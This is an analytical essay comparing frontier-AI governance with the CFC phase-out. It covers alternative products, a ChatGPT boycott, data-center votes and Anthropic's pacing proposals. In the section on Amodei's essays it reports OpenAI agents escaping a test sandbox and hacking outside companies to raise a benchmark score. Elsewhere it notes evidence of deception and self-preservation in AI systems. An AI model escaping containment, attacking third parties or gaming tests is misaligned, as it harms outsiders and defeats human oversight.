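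The sum is of the same order as Allied-Signal's ten-year budget for CFC alternatives, but Allied-Signal was trying to replace a much smaller business. Governments are also paying for much of this search, whereas they left the search for substitute refrigerants mainly to the chemical companies.

LawZero has not decided what it will sell. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might build its method into the models of companies such as Cohere, or one day offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT. Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will grow by nearly 500 percent to $21 billion by 2035. That implies a market of only about $3.5 billion now, and the forecast covers many products besides Scientist AI.

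Today's leading firms would not have the head start that DuPont had with HFC-134a, because the main work on Scientist AI is happening outside the frontier laboratories. But they have the chips and staff to copy a published method if it works. Nvidia, which supplies their chips, donated computing resources to LawZero in July 2026. Nvidia could sell chips for Scientist AI as easily as for agents, so it has less to lose from this substitute than OpenAI does.

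### Selling existing models while stronger ones wait

Companies could also accept a limit on new models and keep selling the ones they have, so customers would not need to change anything. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people have only begun to discover what existing systems can do, so developers could still improve products by adapting the same models to more kinds of work.

A laboratory under such a limit would save the cost of training its next model, which could make it more profitable for a few years, especially if its competitors faced the same limit. But its margins might shrink later. If the limit were a fixed amount of computing power, slower companies could eventually reach it, and customers could choose among several models of similar quality. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become commodities of this kind by the late 1970s.

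The limit could lower a laboratory's value even if its sales held up. Investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion were presumably paying partly for models it had not yet built, whereas DuPont's shareholders had no comparable hopes for CFC-12.

The leading firms would start with a large advantage because they already own the strongest models, but they would keep it only as long as everyone obeyed the rules. A stronger model from a company outside the rules would attract the customers who most wanted better performance, and a national ban might move the work to other countries. Keep The Future Human says that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by relocating, and therefore calls for an international one.

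Scher thinks inspectors could detect the largest violations. One H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Smaller sites are harder to find. The draft treaty would require countries to report clusters larger than about eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, and keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would slow a large training run much more than ordinary use.

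Scher acknowledges that these methods are at an early stage and that a ban on research would be difficult to verify. Allowing existing models also assumes that none of them is already too dangerous. Scher thought so in August 2025, but said governments would have to draw the line elsewhere if that changed. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in existing systems. CFC producers had a similar problem with a freeze on production, which would have kept damaging the ozone layer at the existing rate.

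### Models with proven safety properties

A company could keep building general models if it could guarantee that they would stay within certain limits. Keep The Future Human proposes that a guarantee consist of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut a system down.

When Aguirre wrote the essay, engineers could produce such proofs for quite short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expected AI to help prove much more about larger programs, including the software that surrounds a model and eventually the model itself. But proving that a shutdown command works is easier than proving that a general system will never cause serious harm. The second proof would first require a precise definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition strong enough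 to survive a powerful system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

The commercial case rests mainly on people's distrust of current models. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If an insurer covered only models with strong guarantees, a bank or hospital might pay extra for one. Patriquin also cites a March 2026 RAND report for the claim that investment in trust and security could pay for itself by encouraging companies to use more AI.

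Neither point shows that customers will pay more for proven safety. An insurer that refuses cover has not offered a lower premium for a safer model. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people use AI systems without trusting them. If so, some buyers already accept the risk. Forde contrasted AI with bridges, which people trust because an engineer has approved the design and inspectors check it. That trust depends on rules as well as good engineering.

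Rules could give developers a financial reason to prove their systems safe. Keep The Future Human proposes an international agency that could raise its limit on computing power if developers could provide provable safety guarantees. A developer with such a proof could then build something its competitors could not. It also proposes strict liability for highly general, capable and autonomous systems, which would make operators pay for harm even if the operators had not been careless. Safer systems would therefore cost less to insure. A cap on CFCs would have made expensive replacements worth buying in much the same way.

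Liability could also reduce undercutting. A country cannot easily stop a foreign laboratory from training a risky model, but it can make local companies pay for the harm they cause with it. Large customers with money to lose would then have a reason to buy the safer product. Criminals and hostile governments would have no such reason, so liability would do more to protect the market for proven models than to protect the public.

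The leading firms might do well here because they know their own models and could spread the cost of verification over many customers. But a laboratory that designed its models from the start to make their behavior provable might overtake them. Nobody has sold a general model with a proof of its overall behavior, so there is no record of price or performance to settle the question.

### How far has each candidate got?

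The six stages from molecule to product apply to AI with only slight changes. The table shows how far each candidate has progressed as a replacement for frontier models, so a tool that works in one field has only partly passed the later stages.

| Stage | Narrow tools | Scientist AI | Existing models | Models with proven safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Complete for many tasks | Published | Complete | In outline |
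| Way to build it | Known where suitable data exist | Requirements published; data process unfinished | Known | Known for some software, not for a general model's overall behavior |
| Safety tests | Established methods for many tools | Experiments proposed | Have found deceptive behavior | None on a complete product |
| Fit with customers' work | Good for set tasks | First products planned for 2027 | Good | Unknown |
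| Full-scale production | Yes, for some tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Acceptable price | Yes, for some tasks | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Scientist AI is less developed as a complete replacement than HFC-134a was when DuPont supported limits in September 1986. DuPont could already estimate how long its replacements would take, and a year later it could estimate their cost. LawZero has given a date for its first products, but neither a date nor a cost estimate for a system that could do the work of a frontier model.

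## Could a boycott by AI users work as the aerosol boycott did?

A boycott can change how one AI company behaves, but without a law behind it, it is unlikely to slow the development of stronger models. Shoppers who swapped CFC sprays for pumps put less gas into the air. But the largest recent AI campaign, QuitGPT, asks people to leave ChatGPT and recommends other companies' chatbots, including some from frontier laboratories, so someone who switches to Claude, for example, pays a different laboratory to build the next model.

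### QuitGPT

QuitGPT began as a protest against a donation. Futurism reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million in 2025 to a fund supporting Donald Trump. The organizers also objected that the US immigration agency ICE used a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model. The campaign surged at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. Farrant (2026) describes in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* how OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

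The organizers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. None of these demands concerns how powerful the models become, and the organizers said, "we are not an anti-AI movement."

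The campaign's count of its supporters has grown quickly. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gave an early figure of 17,000 people who had pledged on the website to cancel or said they already had. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants by early March, then 2.5 million, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and later 4.5 million. But these larger totals include people who did not cancel, because QuitGPT counts anyone who joined on its site or shared the boycott on social media, according to a footnote there.

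Psst.org's introduction to the interview credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel subscriptions, but the organizers estimated 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 people they counted. Psst.org had not verified that figure either.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports independent data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, which show a sharp but brief reaction. Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and on 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Yet ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily US users than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

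OpenAI met part of one of the boycott's demands. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company should not have rushed the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The boycott probably helped, but the organizers also credit pressure from employees, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

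In February 2026 the podcaster Scott Galloway launched a broader campaign, asking people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten consumer technology companies with influence over the Trump administration, Fortune (2026) reported. The campaign's site, Resist and Unsubscribe, later directed people who wanted to take just one action to QuitGPT, on the grounds that the most effective boycotts had been "narrow and easy". QuitGPT was still active in June, when it issued a new statement in response to reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

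### Boycotts of the technology itself

In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called for something closer to the aerosol boycott. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the frontier laboratories admit they are building something dangerous, have no serious plan for making it safe, and face no government willing to stop them. The boycott would last until developers could make their systems trustworthy. Marcus thinks human extinction is unlikely but worries about engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. He would rather see developers return to predictable software, such as the programs that plan driving routes.

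A forum post that predates QuitGPT, *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, asked people worried about AI risk to avoid ChatGPT, or at least use it as little and as late as possible, to give safety researchers more time. Its author conceded that a small group might have no effect on the market. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many of the boycotters' concerns but argues that people cannot boycott AI out of existence.

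Nobody seems to have counted how many people have given up generative AI for these reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the idea has failed or hardly anyone has organized around it.

### How does a chatbot compare with a spray can?

| Condition | CFC sprays, mid-1970s | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing without | Easy: pumps, sticks and roll-ons | Easy to leave one chatbot, hard to avoid AI |
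| Seeing which product carries the risk | Hard before warning labels in 1977 | Hard: many products contain AI |
| Leaving one supplier | Reduced CFC use if the buyer chose a pump | Often moves the business to a rival |
| Who pays | Mostly shoppers | Consumers, businesses and investors |
| Company between the public and the producer | Marketers such as SC Johnson | None for ChatGPT; app makers for some other uses |

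The historian Rutger Bregman, in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could buy a different brand of coffee or beer. Switching brands is a good way to punish a seller, but switching from one CFC deodorant to another would have done nothing for the ozone layer. Similarly, the QuitGPT campaign's suggested replacements include Claude and Google's Gemini, which are also frontier models. The campaign also suggests smaller services, such as Lumo and Confer, that it describes as more private or open-source. Moving to one of those might take money away from frontier developers, depending on whose models the service runs.

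Giving up AI altogether is much harder. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), written by a marketing firm, points out that AI runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. People may not know they are using it, let alone which company trained the model.

Buying the product is also less directly linked to the harm with AI than it was with aerosols. Each CFC spray can that a shopper did not buy meant a little less gas in the air. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI would come from models that do not exist yet. Using ChatGPT less does not make those models safer, and it delays them only if the lost revenue would have paid for training.

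### How much of the money comes from consumers?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage, reports that consumers and businesses each supplied about half of that revenue. The consumer share had been about 60 percent at the start of the year, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

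ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only about 8.5 percent of them pay. These nearly 100 million paying users bring in $5 billion of consumer revenue a quarter, or about $50 each. QuitGPT's 200,000 cancellations would therefore cost OpenAI about $10 million a quarter, or 0.1 percent of its revenue.

A user who deletes the free version costs OpenAI even less revenue and saves it the expense of answering their questions. OpenAI now earns some money from free users through advertising. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts this ad revenue at an annualized $3 billion after a holiday spike, which is less than $3 a year for each free user.

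Much of the money for building models comes from investors rather than customers. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so it must have spent about $21 billion, of which consumers covered roughly 25%. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that revenue was growing fast but the company was still far from profitable. Investors made up the difference. They recently put in $11 billion, about enough to cover one more quarterly loss of that size.

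QuitGPT's organizers see those losses as a weakness and say they have already cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so this figure can only be a rough estimate. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March, around the height of the boycott, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Who could play SC Johnson's part?

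OpenAI makes its models and also sells ChatGPT under its own name, so there is no separate household brand that could respond to a ChatGPT boycott by switching suppliers. But an app maker that builds OpenAI's models into its own software could switch to a narrow tool, or to a model trained below some limit on computing power, announce the change, and keep its customers.

SC Johnson, however, had a cheaper propellant that worked well in furniture polish. An app maker can also save money by choosing a cheaper model, but that model may come from the same laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched its GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex programming for about a fifth of the cost per task. A company that switched from Astra to Sol would cut its bill but still be OpenAI's customer. The first company to give up frontier models would probably be one that hardly needed them, much as SC Johnson seems to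 have had few CFC products left to convert.

Large customers have more power than individuals. At the University of Edinburgh, one person inspired by QuitGPT collected 500 signatures on a petition asking the university to cancel an AI contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would take away as much revenue as losing about 5,000 subscribers. A university could perhaps do this without much harm to itself, but a bank or software company would worry that its competitors would keep using the strongest models.

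Cloud companies look like the least promising candidates. They earn money by renting out the chips that frontier models run on, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own models.

Anthropic acted a little like SC Johnson in February 2026. It turned down business on principle, and the public rewarded it. According to Lee, subscription revenue through the Claude app rose 28 percent one day and 25 percent the next. But Anthropic produces frontier AI itself, and by the third quarter it reported revenue of about $17 billion, more than OpenAI, though the two companies calculate revenue differently. A closer comparison would be a CFC producer that won customers from DuPont by behaving better and kept making CFCs.

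### The November 2026 votes on data centers

People can also refuse to host the data centers that AI needs. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 47 local measures on data centers, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took about 73 percent of some 260,000 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Other counts are lower, including CNBC's 41, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

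Ten of the 47 measures were only advisory, but most of the others were legally binding, unlike a boycott. Fourteen banned data centers above a certain size or power demand, usually 25 megawatts.

Most voters were not trying to stop stronger AI. In a survey that Lundry cites, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, while 15 percent named harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in finding that people were not afraid of its technology, but other accounts report similar concerns. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organizer says people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centers, and Mahoney adds air pollution and water shortages. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable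 message* (Betz, 2026) mentions land use, local control and the speed of AI construction.

A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power plants and using less water, which would help its neighbors but would not make the models it trains any less dangerous.

An AI company turned away by one town could also build its data center in another. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town. A company could not avoid Oregon's 1975 ban on CFC sprays without giving up its customers in the state, but OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT to residents of an Ohio town that rejected its data center.

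Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in data center construction, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). If several large states imposed such a pause, computing power would cost more and become available later, whatever the voters' reasons, though companies could still build abroad.

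### What could a boycott achieve without a law?

A boycott is most likely to succeed when the company would lose little by meeting its demand. OpenAI lost little by amending a military contract, but it would lose much of the growth its investors are paying for if it gave up stronger models. To win that demand, customers would have to threaten far more of its income.

Even a boycott as large as the one against aerosol sprays might not be enough. Americans' use of spray cans fell by a total of 23 percent in the 1970s. If ChatGPT lost the same share of its paying users, it would lose about 23 million people, but OpenAI gained about 22 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

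Losing that many subscribers would still worry investors, especially now that OpenAI reportedly wants its employees to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). But investors can move their money to a rival as easily as customers can. To slow frontier AI development, a boycott would have to hit all the leading laboratories at once and include many of their business customers, who would be giving up something much more useful to them than hair spray.

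A boycott's effect on governments may matter more. Public worry about sprays helped bring about the 1978 ban, and Marcus also relies on governments, proposing a deal with China in response to the objection that China would carry on. A large boycott of generative AI could show politicians that voters care about dangerous models as well as electricity bills. QuitGPT's numbers are not evidence of that, because its organizers recruited people over military contracts and political donations.

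## Do AI companies' calls for limits resemble DuPont's change of position?

AI companies' calls for limits resemble DuPont's position in 1986 more than its decision in 1988. The companies want to slow the growth of their technology, not end it, and they want competitors to face the same rules. But Anthropic, which has published the most detailed proposal, wants a federal law that lets states set stricter rules, while DuPont wanted American rules to be no stricter than a treaty. Anthropic also has no safer product ready to replace the one it sells. It has started to slow down without a law requiring it to, though forecasters estimate that its six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

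### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

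The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In this respect the letter is closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set up a framework without limiting CFCs, than to anything DuPont said.

The signatories included people who run research at these companies, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pachocki soon went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means getting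 an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and on 12 September he called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

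The other reason was an accident at OpenAI. In July, the company's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

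He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November he outlined a law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main provisions:

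- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
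- After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

The wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. Without it, a company can immediately use each new model to develop the next one, so each improvement speeds up the one after it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause and calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

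### How other AI leaders responded

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, backed its general direction. On 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Two of the three made new statements on the day of Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. However, supporting a principle requires little of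 a company, and Amodei's outline was more specific about what companies would have to do.

### Did Anthropic slow down before a law required it?

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety incident prompted it. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

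As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to research more capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's place in the race, but Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

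The waiting periods would matter more because they would apply to each new model. The table compares Lifland's median estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
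|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised. Even under that assumption, a 60-day wait would gain about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

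The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new plan to slowing to 85.

Anthropic has still done more than DuPont did in 1986, when DuPont supported a limit but kept making CFCs as before. DuPont's 1988 promise to stop production went much further than a 14-day wait, though it had no firm date. OpenAI also paused training in July, but Altman said the security breach had forced it to.

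### Is the request for a cap or for an end?

None of the companies has asked for an end to frontier AI. Amodei's waiting period is weaker than the limit on worldwide emissions that DuPont supported in 1986, because it would delay more capable models without limiting how capable they eventually become. It is closer to the Alliance's proposal that year to limit the rate of growth.

OpenAI's proposal is more like a cap that companies could raise by proving that their safeguards work. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training could be the strictest measure, depending on what officials considered an unacceptable risk. Lifland doubts that officials could avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

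The AI Futures Project wants something closer to a freeze. It proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

### Would the limits bind rivals?

The law Amodei proposes would bind every frontier company in the United States, and he argues that only a law can ensure that all of them comply. Companies also can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He does not name the legal obstacle in that passage, but it is probably competition law.

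Amodei is asking for a rule that applies only at home, which is what DuPont most feared, although he also wants coordination with China eventually. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious, and he would slow Chinese companies by other means. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three measures that Amodei wants Congress to pass for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. DuPont could not keep European producers from getting the raw materials for CFCs, so it needed a treaty more than Anthropic does.

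Lifland doubts that a domestic law would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

### Does a harsher rule threaten?

When Amodei wrote his September essay, AI companies faced nothing like the court-ordered deadline for new CFC rules in 1986, and President Trump was saying that no regulation was needed, according to *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026).

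The threat had grown by the time of the second essay. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

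| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

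The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and he feared that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a harsher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, Reason reported in November 2026. Any of these proposals would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so an outright ban still looks unlikely.

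Fear of such a ban could explain some of the detail and urgency of Amodei's November proposal, but not why he began asking for regulation. He had already testified to the Senate in favor of it in 2023, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

In that proposal, however, Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", whereas DuPont wanted the treaty to set the ceiling for American rules. He also says that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying mainly to avoid a harsher rule would normally ask for a ceiling and protection from lawsuits. But Amodei says states should be free to go further in "most areas" rather than all, so a lot could depend on the exceptions.

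### Would Anthropic profit from the limit?

DuPont expected to replace a cheap product with a more expensive one. Under limits on frontier AI, Anthropic would mostly keep selling its existing models, and slower development would delay the growth its investors are paying for. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public.

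Anthropic could still benefit relative to its competitors. Karpf, a critic of technology executives, points out that Anthropic was already ahead. If every company slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But a waiting period might hurt the leader more than its rivals. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same definition, a company whose new model merely caught up with Anthropic's could use it immediately, while Anthropic would have to wait to use its next one. A law that covered every new model above a fixed level would not have this effect.

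Investors did not treat the November announcements as bad news. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, The Straits Times reported. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen below its initial price and recovered, so one morning's gain is poor evidence that the limits would be profitable.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but small developers can't.

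The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules cover small companies. If complying cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic, with about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, would spend less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue on compliance. A company with $200 million in annual sales would spend 25 percent. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, while Sacks was worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. Whether the law would burden those models depends on how Congress defines "frontier".

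*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The employees had already given the usual reply in their letter, that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's later conduct supports both sides, because it slowed down without permission but adopted a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone.

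Some critics who favor regulation distrust the companies too. Noah wants rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the evaluators in Amodei's September plan had no power to punish anyone, unlike the bank supervisors he compared them to. The November outline partly meets this objection by letting the government block a model. Karpf also complained that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November.

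Anthropic's position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify, gives Sacks some further support. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign an open letter on such models and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Stopping distillation might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open-weights models.

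### What would separate self-interest from concern?

There is already good evidence that the concern is genuine. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and employees of competing companies signed the same letter. There is also evidence of self-interest, since Anthropic has chosen a much shorter wait for itself than it recommends for the whole industry. That choice is consistent with believing in the danger but fearing falling behind, and also with wanting a reputation for caution without giving up much.

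Congress could help distinguish between these explanations by exempting small developers from the costly audits. If Anthropic still supported the law, Sacks's explanation would be much weaker. Anthropic's response to a rule that threatened its lead would be another test. The AI Futures Project favors capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but Lifland reports that Amodei prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards.

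Internal records would also help. Historians know about DuPont's 1986 ozone calculations and the prices it hoped to charge for its substitutes. The equivalent for Anthropic would be its forecasts of how a waiting period would affect its revenue and its lead over OpenAI.

Anthropic's conduct in 2027 may provide evidence sooner. The company has said that it will extend the training delay if its safety work is not ready by January, and that it may lengthen the 14-day wait. If it did either while OpenAI and Google pressed ahead, it would be accepting a real disadvantage for the sake of caution.
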